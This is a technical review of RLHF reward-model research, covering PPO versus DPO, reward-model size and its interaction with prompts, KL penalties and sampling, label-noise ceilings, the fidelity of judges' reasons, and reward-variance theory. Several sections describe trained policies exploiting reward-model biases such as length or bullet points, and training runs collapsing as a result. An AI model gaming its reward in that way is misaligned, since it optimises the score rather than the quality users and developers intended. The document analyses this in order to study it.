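Better data did not steadily increase PPO's advantage over DPO. Across the five datasets in the comparison, ordered from weakest to strongest, the advantage was 1.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, and 1.2 points.

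The study's best-known results compare a 70B reward model with a 13B one. With best-of-16, the 70B model improved on the starting policy by 10.3 points and the 13B model by 5.8. After PPO, the average scores were 62.8 with the 70B model and 62.2 with the 13B model. The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tests, so the smaller gap after PPO doesn't by itself show that PPO lost nearly all the benefit of the better reward model. The best-of-16 average leaves out tests that don't need long answers, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which preference training had almost no effect. Two tests appear in both sets of results and can be compared directly: GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's.

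| Reward model and its training data | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| 13B, larger mixture | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| 70B, larger mixture | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

With UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 machine-labeled pairs, the 70B reward model beat the 13B one on GSM8K by 6.5 points in best-of-16 and by 5.0 after PPO, so most of the improvement reached the policy. The 70B model trained on the larger mixture was the best of the four at picking correct mathematics answers from 16 samples, yet the policy trained with it using PPO scored 6.5 points lower than the one trained with the 70B UltraFeedback model. On AlpacaEval 2, the same reward model had the worst best-of-16 result and by far the best PPO result.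 Best-of-16, which measures how well a reward model selects among a frozen policy's samples, was therefore a poor guide to the results of PPO.

The comparison of reward model sizes also varied the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 with the 13B reward models and 0.0325 with the 70B ones, because those values worked best for each size. This is a fair comparison of tuned recipes, but the 0.6-point difference reflects the combined effect of a larger reward model and a weaker penalty.

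### Cross differences from the published tables

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9B policy with a 9B or 32B reward model, sampling 4 or 16 responses per prompt. They did this with both PPO and GRPO and reported the average score on five tests in mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. Ivison and colleagues combined the two sizes of reward model with two sets of about 61,000 prompts. One was UltraFeedback alone, and the other replaced many of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and code.

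In the table below, one improvement is always the larger reward model.

| Study | Other change | Measure | Neither | Larger reward model only | Other change only | Both | Cross difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou | 16 samples, PPO | Five-test average | 52.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Hou | 16 samples, GRPO | Five-test average | 52.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.9 | −0.8 |
| Ivison | Mixed prompts, UltraFeedback reward models | GSM8K | 53.0 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 | −3.0 |
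| Ivison | Mixed prompts, larger-mixture reward models | GSM8K | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 | +1.0 |
| Ivison | Mixed prompts, UltraFeedback reward models | Coding | 47.7 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 48.4 | +1.0 |
| Ivison | Mixed prompts, larger-mixture reward models | Coding | 46.8 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 44.9 | +1.8 |
| Ivison | Mixed prompts, UltraFeedback reward models | Overall average | 62.2 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 62.4 | −0.1 |
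| Ivison | Mixed prompts, larger-mixture reward models | Overall average | 61.6 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 0.0 |

In the results of Hou and colleagues, the larger reward model and the extra samples behave like mild substitutes, with no sign of strong complementarity. The 32B reward model improved PPO by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 0.6 with 16. A plausible reason is that both make the training signal less noisy, so a team that has done one has less to gain from the other. Extra samples average out the luck of which responses the policy writes, and a larger reward model should make fewer scoring errors.

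However, the results on individual tests are too inconsistent to be sure. On the science test GPQA, the cross difference is −1.0 with PPO and +1.0 with GRPO. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, it is +0.4 with PPO and −1.6 with GRPO. Hou and colleagues consider the two algorithms about equally good, so disagreements of this size are probably noise. The cross difference is clearly negative with both algorithms only on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU. The effect of the number of samples also can't be isolated, because the batch size grew in proportion to it.

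The −3.0 for Ivison and colleagues is larger, and it doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because the mixed prompts raised the GSM8K score by 1.5 points under the small reward model and lowered it by 1.5 under the large one. But all the GSM8K scores in the paper are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, a difference of 3.0 points is six answers, and each of the four scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The figure is also positive, not negative, for the other pair of reward models.

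Results also vary randomly between training runs. Ivison and colleagues report the same PPO setup in two tables, with an average of 62.2 in one and 61.7 in the other. That half-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from the 70B reward model. Without repeated runs for each combination, cross differences of this size can't establish whether the inputs are complements or substitutes, but they do make a large interaction on the overall average unlikely.

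### Pairings where the effect changes sign

Ivison and colleagues got quite different results when they targeted a single test, GSM8K. They trained policies on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: the GSM8K training set, mathematics questions from various collections, or UltraFeedback. The GSM8K prompts helped with either of the 70B reward models, and the best policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before PPO. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, however, the GSM8K prompts gave a worse result than the UltraFeedback prompts.

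The effect of the matched prompts changed sign, so prompts and reward model were complements here on any scale. The likely explanation is that the small reward model couldn't score answers to questions unlike those it was trained on. Amazon's team gave the same explanation when harder prompts failed to help their model, but Ivison and colleagues also ran the experiment with better reward models.

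The matched prompts interacted with the reward model much more than the mixed prompts did, probably because the mixed set added little that was new. The 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts are already diverse, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that they contain enough mathematics and code for a general model. The GSM8K prompts, by contrast, matched the test exactly. Few teams have training prompts from the same source as their users' questions, so the 62% is a generous estimate of what a team could expect.

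Ivison and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. As they lowered it, the overall average fell sharply with the 13B reward model but held up much better with the 70B model, where it was highest at a fairly low coefficient. A weaker penalty therefore complements a better reward model.

In these studies, improvements to different parts of the pipeline complemented each other when a weak reward model had to score unfamiliar answers, either because the prompts were unlike its training data or because the policy had moved far from its starting point. But a larger reward model doesn't seem to make extra samples more useful when they come from prompts it can already handle.

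### Why larger policies gained less

Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. With a 32B reward model, training improved a 9B policy by an average of 4.4 percentage points across MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, but improved a 200B policy by only 1.9 points. At first sight, policy quality and reward-model training look like substitutes.

The gain may have shrunk partly because a better policy has fewer wrong answers left to correct. The size of this effect depends on the 200B policy's starting score. The 9B policy started at 32.3% on these three tests, so its 4.4-point gain removed 6.5% of its errors. For its 1.9-point gain to remove the same share of errors, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%. For the two gains to be equal in log-odds, it would have had to start at about 88%. Both starting scores look high for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so having fewer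 errors to correct probably explains only part of the drop.

The gains from reinforcement learning shrank as the policy grew, even when Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model instead of a 32B one. The 32B model may have missed subtle mistakes by the much larger 200B policy, but this probably isn't the full explanation, because the larger reward model should then have restored the gains. The larger policies may already have learned more from their earlier training, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add.

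One comparison from Ivison and colleagues suggests that the starting score matters more than the number of parameters. They repeated their best recipe on an 8B policy built from Llama 3, which started from an average of 61.3, compared with 56.8 for their main policy, an older 13B model. The 8B policy gained 4.5 points and the 13B policy gained 6.0. However, switching to mixed prompts lowered the 8B policy's average from 65.8 to 58.9, while the same change lowered the 13B policy's by only 0.4. The larger drop could be a real interaction between policy and prompts or the result of one training run that went wrong, and there is no way to tell without repeating the run.

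Other inputs also stopped helping quite early. Most of the benefit of sampling more responses came from going from 1 to 4 per prompt, and on AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, sampling 16 gave a clearly worse policy. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 training prompts. The reward kept rising as PPO trained on them, but the MATH and LiveCodeBench scores rose quickly at the start and then barely changed. They recommend 4 or 8 samples per prompt and a moderate number of good prompts.

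Later work suggests that such recommendations don't carry over from one pipeline to another. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to divide a fixed amount of sampling and finds that the ideal number of responses per prompt levels off at a point that depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. The plateau that Hou and colleagues found at 4 to 8 samples is specific to their models and prompts.

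### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies vary the reward model together with another input, and they find interactions more often than the earlier studies did. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares PPO runs whose reward models differed widely in quality. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark all produced similarly good policies, much like the saturation in the Stack Exchange grid. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Top-scoring reward models often failed to help a policy from a different base. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also finds that the most effective reward model depends on the starting policy, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't show which one will work best.

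*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the size of reward models and the method of combining them can be complements. Methods such as averaging the models' scores or using only the lowest score improved substantially when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, while pooling all the preference data worked well at both sizes. These models are much smaller than those now in use, so the finding may not hold at current sizes.

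For reward-model size alone, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) repeats the uneven pattern that Ivison and colleagues saw. It trains a 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B. The 72B reward model gave the best chat results and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but coding scores changed by less than 1%. The 7B reward model tended to reward longer answers.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) comes closest to the design of the 2024 studies. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write down which is better. "Answer-Only" judges give a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges reason first. The policies range from 0.6B to 8B parameters and are trained with online DPO, in which the judge labels fresh pairs from the current policy. A separate 32B judge stands in for the gold reward, and its comparisons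 of the trained policies are converted to Elo ratings. Elo is a log-odds scale, so it avoids the ceiling of a percentage score.

With a 4B judge, the type of judge mattered more as the policy grew. Answer-Only judges trailed Thinking judges by 35 Elo points for the 0.6B policy, but led by 113 for the 1.7B policy, 135 for the 4B and 302 for the 8B. The gap shifted by 337 points between the smallest and largest policies, enough to turn an even match into one with odds of about 7 to 1. The reported 95% intervals for the gaps at those two sizes, −134 to 49 and 158 to 573, don't overlap. But these intervals reflect only the stored comparisons between stories. Each combination had a single training run, and another run might have given a different gap.

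The 32B judge, itself an Answer-Only model, may also be unreliable. When Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger judge to compare stories from some of the 4B policies, it preferred the Answer-Only side in only 42 of 80 cases. One of those policies opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

A 4B policy kept improving as its judge grew well beyond 4B. With Answer-Only judges, the policy's five best ratings averaged 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. No run made both the judge and the policy larger at once, so it remains unknown whether their sizes are complements. Raychev and colleagues fit a formula to their results that adds 176 Elo points for each doubling of the policy and 136 for each doubling of the judge. The formula has no interaction term, so it assumes that the gain from doubling one does not depend on the size of the other.

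The largest published interaction comes from a much smaller experiment that used a program to check answers and no preference pairs. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on one problem from AIME 2025. They started from three policies: the ordinary model, which solved the problem 3.9% of the time; a version fine-tuned on the correct solution, which solved it 26.6% of the time; and a version trained to avoid the solution, which never solved it in 128 attempts. They then trained each policy with either a reward for the correct final answer alone or one that also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps.

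| Starting policy | Final-answer reward | Partial-credit reward | Gain from partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 92.2% | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the solution | 85.9% | 86.7% | 0.8 |

A better starting policy raises the value of partial credit by 82 points between the first two rows, where the inputs are strong complements, and lowers it by 81 points between the last two, where they are strong substitutes. The first model never reached the right answer under either reward, although it learned some of the intermediate steps with partial credit. The ordinary model seldom reached the full solution by chance, so it learned little until it was rewarded for partial progress. The fine-tuned model found correct answers often enough to learn from them directly. A two-by-two experiment on either pair of adjacent rows would have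 given a large, clear interaction, but the two interactions would have had opposite signs.

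## Does reward accuracy keep rising, and do the gains reach the policy?

In the AIME experiment, a program checked the final answers, so the reward for them was never wrong. Open-ended prompts need a learned reward model, and the usual way to improve one is to raise its accuracy on test pairs. The value of doing so depends on how far accuracy can still rise and how much that improves the trained policy.

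### What improves with scale

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how reward models scale, which required far more preference pairs than labelers could supply. The study trained models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred.

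They had first compared three websites by training a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from the Stack Exchange mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. Much of what makes an answer good therefore seems to carry over from one subject to another.

The effect of scale depended on the type of test. On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but has a planted error or misses the question, models of every size kept improving as the data grew. On objective tests, where only one of the two answers is correct, the 72B model improved on every test, the 1.5B model improved on none, and the 7B model got worse on some of the harder ones. Subjective tests ask which answer a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a trained annotator or GPT-4 preferred. On these, more data didn't help at any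 size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B.

These results are for test loss, which can rise even if accuracy doesn't fall, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong and a reward model ranks every pair correctly. Its loss is 0.56 if it gives the better answer a 75% chance of winning, but 0.79 if it gives a 95% chance. Overconfidence probably isn't the main explanation here, because more data still didn't help when Wang and colleagues recalculated the loss after rescaling the scores and adjusting for length and formatting. A larger model did help after these adjustments, except on GPT-4's choices.

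Length explains part of the pattern. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Further training mainly raised the second figure. A reward model that stops favoring long answers becomes more accurate on most tests, but scores worse with judges that favor them. When the 72B model chose the best of 256 responses, its choices scored highest on AlpacaEval after only 600,000 training pairs, but on Arena-Hard, which instructs its judge to value conciseness, they kept improving until about 10 million.

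A reward model trained on votes can also serve as the starting point for training on labeled pairs. With about 7,000 labeled pairs, starting from the 72B *WorldPM* model raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was half as large, from 79.4% to 83.0%, so votes and labeled pairs substitute for each other on this test. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports no benefit with 82,000 pairs. There, a 72B reward model that started from *WorldPM* learned faster at first but finished at 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 95.2% for one that started from an ordinary chat model.

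Developers can also use more compute when the reward model judges answers. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to reason before choosing between two answers. For a chat prompt, the model writes weighted criteria and applies them. For mathematics or code, it first solves the problem itself. They trained the models on examples of such reasoning from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

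At 32B, this raised average accuracy on three benchmarks to 81.2%, from 77.4% for a model trained to give its verdict directly. The gain was only 0.5 points on RewardBench, where both models were above 90%, but 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. GPT-4 supplied most of the RMB labels, so reasoning apparently helps with some subjective judgments, or at least with predicting another model's preferences. Average accuracy rose from 73.9% at 7B to 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B, with no sign of a plateau, although three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. Longer reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens per judgment, also helped, but it increases the compute needed for policy training, which requires a judgment for every sampled response.

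### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Accuracy on a test set can stop rising because the reward model has stopped improving or because the test labels are unreliable. Suppose the labels match the true preference with probability $q$, the reward model does so with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

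If $q$ is 0.75, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of 75%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as five. To detect that improvement as reliably as with perfect labels, a team would need at least four times as many test pairs.

The ceiling limits the reward model's measured accuracy, not its actual accuracy. Random errors in training labels mostly shrink the gaps between scores without reversing their order, so with enough pairs a reward model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, although a test with equally noisy labels can't show this.

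If the labelers and the reward model share a bias, however, their errors aren't independent. If both favor long answers, for example, they make some of the same mistakes, and measured accuracy can exceed the ceiling. A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, because part of it must come from predicting the labelers' errors.

In other cases, people disagree without anyone having made an error. Suppose that when the user is panicking about a presentation, three quarters of people would prefer the warm reply and the rest would prefer the blunt one. A reward model with no information about who is asking can predict the next person's choice at most 75% of the time, even if it is trained on more pairs.

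The results in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that some benchmarks are close to such a ceiling. The paper tests 20 language models as judges, from 4B models to the strongest commercial systems of late 2025. On Chatbot Arena votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark, they all scored between 60.4% and 69.8%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 62.2%, but on RewardBench 2 they scored 92.0% and 82.7%. The low PPE scores are probably due more to the votes than to the judges.

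### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

To test this without noisy labels, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced people with reward models. They trained ten copies of Llama 3 8B as reward models and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was another copy of Llama 3 8B, and they optimized it with best-of-N or PPO. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

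$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and against the gold standard. (Wen and colleagues use this to measure "regret", although a higher value is better.)

More accurate proxy reward models usually gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and delivered improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Based on the reported Kendall's tau, another rank statistic, a team choosing the more accurate of two reward models would get the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO.

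Even in an ideal case, accuracy has diminishing returns. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed, as Wen and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis. For best-of-N, the share of the possible improvement that the reward model delivers is then

$$\sin\big(180^\circ \times (a - 0.5)\big)$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses. The share is 31% at an accuracy of 60%, 71% at 75%, and 95% at 90%. The first 15-point increase in accuracy adds 40 points to the share and the second adds 24, although no other input is scarce.

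Real errors don't always follow the theory. Some best-of-N results in the experiment didn't fit the theoretical curve, and proxies with similar accuracy could differ in how much the gold reward fell as N grew. How informative accuracy is also depends on the test pairs. It was most informative for PPO when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model ends up comparing mostly good answers.

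Surprisingly, testing the reward models on the policy's own responses gave no consistent benefit. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. In contrast, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's. This disagreement may come from the flipped labels, which spread errors across all types of response, so that accuracy on any reasonable sample would be informative. If a reward model instead makes most of its errors on one type of response, such as long and confident answers, a benchmark with few such answers will miss them.

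In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that, in their experiments, moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were three T5 models with 60 to 770 million parameters that wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, the team saved each reward model at different points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness.

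The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models graded the finished policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were hardly higher than those of the best reward models under test. The results appear as surface plots without error bars, and the listed settings include only one random seed. Chance alone would usually produce a paradox, since the most accurate of ten equally useful reward models would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The pattern recurred across all three tasks and all three model sizes, which makes luck less likely, but those nine comparisons aren't independent if the same reward models trained policies of every size.

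Even if the effect is real, accuracy may not be the cause, because the more accurate reward models had usually trained for longer. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation, and an overfitted reward model can still do well on test pairs similar to its training data. The reward models that trained the best policies also gave more varied scores on two of the three tasks, and variance can matter independently of accuracy. The experiment shows that the most accurate checkpoint isn't always the best choice, but it doesn't justify preferring a less accurate reward model when nothing else differs.

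### Small gains near the top of a benchmark

Modern reward models are much more accurate on standard benchmarks than earlier ones. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's reward models scored 92.0% on RewardBench at 7B, 93.2% at 14B, 93.6% at 32B and 95.2% at 72B. The error rate fell by 40% from the smallest model to the largest. As described earlier, the 72B reward model gave the best chat results and raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points, but coding performance hardly changed.

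However, a higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better result on Arena-Hard. The Nvidia team suggests that once scores pass 90%, further gains matter less than whether the policy can exploit the reward model. The 7B reward model, which favored longer answers, was easy to exploit, and the policy trained with it scored substantially lower on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. Low RewardBench scores were more informative, since reward models with low scores typically produced poor policies.

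Part of the 72B model's advantage may come from the training settings. The experiments used the same recipe, with no KL penalty, for every size of reward model. In separate tests, training with the 7B reward model was unstable even with a small penalty. Limiting extreme rewards and averaging the loss differently extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. Similar changes didn't help with the 72B reward model and a different policy. A team that can't use a larger reward model may therefore be able to close some of the gap by choosing optimizer settings more carefully.

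The 3-point gain on AIME is also less impressive because the score varied by 2 points, from 51.2% to 53.2%, across the three sets of stabilizing measures tested with the 7B reward model. The training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, so any effect on either subject was indirect.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect on code. They trained a 32B policy with each of two 72B reward models. The one that started from *WorldPM* raised the policy's score by 7.9 points on their own coding test, 5.0 on instruction following, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. But their coding test uses a language model to compare answers, following the Arena-Hard method, while the one in *Nemotron-Cascade* checks whether programs work. A better reward model could easily make code look better to a judge without making it correct more often.

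### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a reward model gives reasons for its verdicts, researchers can also check whether those reasons are sound. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. If it rewards bullet points in general, the policy will learn to use them.

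To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each test pair, then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive factors. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Fidelity varies much more than accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the 20 judges ranged from 72.5% to 79.9% in accuracy and from 30.6% to 73.7% in fidelity. Two 32B versions of *RM-R1* averaged 81.5% and 81.2% accuracy in their developers' own tests, but on HelpSteer3, half of the first version's correct verdicts had faulty reasons, compared with a third of the second's.

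Lai and colleagues trained an 8B policy with each of several reward models. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the evaluations, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had faulty reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

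Across all the reward models in the comparison, the correlation between HelpSteer3 accuracy and the policy's average score was only 0.37, while for fidelity it was 0.95. But there were only seven reward models, and the collapsed run has a large influence. The correlations change as follows when that run is left out:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
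|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but six reward models are too few to establish differences this small. Fidelity may be most useful for spotting reward models that will make training collapse.

The most convincing evidence comes from two 8B reward models that differ only in how they were rewarded during training. One was rewarded for any correct verdict, and the other only when both its verdict and its reasons were correct. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, but the second model's fidelity was 4 to 8 points higher, and its policy averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the first model's policy. The second policy scored higher on Arena-Hard (59.5 versus 53.1) but lower on the instruction-following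 test IFBench (26.9 versus 30.3).

In another comparison, the policy's average score didn't fall when fidelity did. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity by 4 to 8 points on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original model. The 0.3-point difference may be noise, but fidelity clearly doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

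Another concern is that one model both wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest fidelity on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects similarity to Gemini. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using human annotators' reasons, and it finds the same gap between verdicts and reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one example, the user wanted advertisements within a length limit. o3-mini praised a response for its heading "Under 100 Characters", whereas o3 checked the length. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons during reward-model training also improved the policy's creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 by 7%.

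### Why the studies disagree

The four main comparisons varied accuracy in different ways.

| Study | What made the reward models differ | What graded the policies | Did higher accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen | Share of training labels flipped at random | The gold reward model | Usually, and more reliably with best-of-N |
| Chen | Length of training | Separate reward models of similar accuracy | Only up to a point |
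| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Size | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding tests | The largest did best in chat, but benchmark rank was an unreliable guide |
| Lai | Size, base model and training method | Eight benchmarks | Weakly, mainly because of one collapsed run |

Accuracy predicts policy quality best when the reward models differ mainly in how many random errors they make, as in the flipped-label experiment. Random errors partly cancel out over many responses, and a policy can't easily learn to exploit them. Reward models from different developers also make different kinds of errors. A consistent preference for length or bullet points may lower benchmark accuracy only slightly, but the policy can exploit it in every response.

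The range of accuracy matters too, because if all the candidate reward models score between 92% and 95%, differences in their biases can easily outweigh differences in accuracy. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a clear result. In the PPO experiments for RewardBench 2, reward models with a wide range of accuracy produced similar policies, although Lai and colleagues report that the same benchmark predicted best-of-N results well.

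The weaker link between benchmark accuracy and policy performance under PPO fits the other evidence. In best-of-N, the reward model only ranks a limited sample of ordinary responses, whereas during PPO or GRPO the policy can move toward responses that the reward model overrates. The PPE study used DPO to test how well reward-model metrics predict the performance of trained policies. Lai and colleagues point out that a test with DPO can't show how a reward model will hold up when the policy keeps generating new responses. A team planning to use PPO or GRPO can use benchmark accuracy to rule out poor reward models, but it needs short training runs with its own policy to choose among the good ones.

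## What does a policy need from a reward model besides accuracy?

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy badly. PPO and GRPO learn from the differences between the scores of sampled responses, and accuracy doesn't measure the size of those differences. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

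### Why nearly equal scores slow training

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is poor, B is decent and C is excellent, and the policy writes them with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. In the simplest kind of policy, each response $y$ has one adjustable number, its logit $s_y$, and raising the logit makes the response more likely. Training follows the gradient of the average reward:

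$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A response has a large effect on training only if the policy writes it often and its score is far from the average. Reward variance combines the two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2$$

The length of the gradient can't exceed the square root of this variance, so when the variance is close to zero, training has almost no gradient to follow.

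One reward model scores responses A, B and C as 0, 0.01 and 1. It ranks every pair correctly, but the reward variance is only about 0.019 because it barely separates A and B, which make up 98% of the policy's output. Another model scores them 0, 1 and 0.5. It wrongly puts B above C, but the variance is about 0.245 and the gradient is 14 times as long. If the gold rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average gold reward initially rises 58 times as fast with the less accurate model. The quickest way to improve at first is to write B instead of A, and this model strongly rewards that change.

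The advantage is temporary. The less accurate model eventually leads the policy to write B almost every time, while the accurate one leads it to write C.

### What the theorems prove

A real language model writes one token at a time and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a gradient that starts small might conceivably grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. With scores between −1 and 1,

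$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{L^2J^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $J$ bounds how fast the logits change with the parameters. $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL coefficient. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the gold reward, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much on any of them. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten.

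This is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The bound is also too loose to predict how long a real run will take, because with responses of up to 512 tokens, $L^2$ alone divides it by about 262,000.

A second theorem covers the simple policy with one logit per response. For any starting policy and any number $T$, there is a perfectly accurate reward model for which $t_\gamma$ is at least proportional to $T$. There is also a reward model that ranks at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of the pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses, and yet gives

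$$t_\gamma = \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^\gamma)}\right)$$

Here $y^\gamma$ is a response whose gold reward is more than $\gamma$ above the starting average. With 1,000 possible responses, this second reward model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

The proof constructs the accurate model so that all its scores lie within a range of width $1/T$. The inaccurate model correctly gives the top score to $y^\gamma$, the response the policy needs to learn, but ranks all the other responses wrongly. A more general version of the proof gives the same contrast for almost any two levels of accuracy.

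These results show that accurate reward models can have low variance, but not that they usually do. They also don't apply to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts, without changing any rankings.

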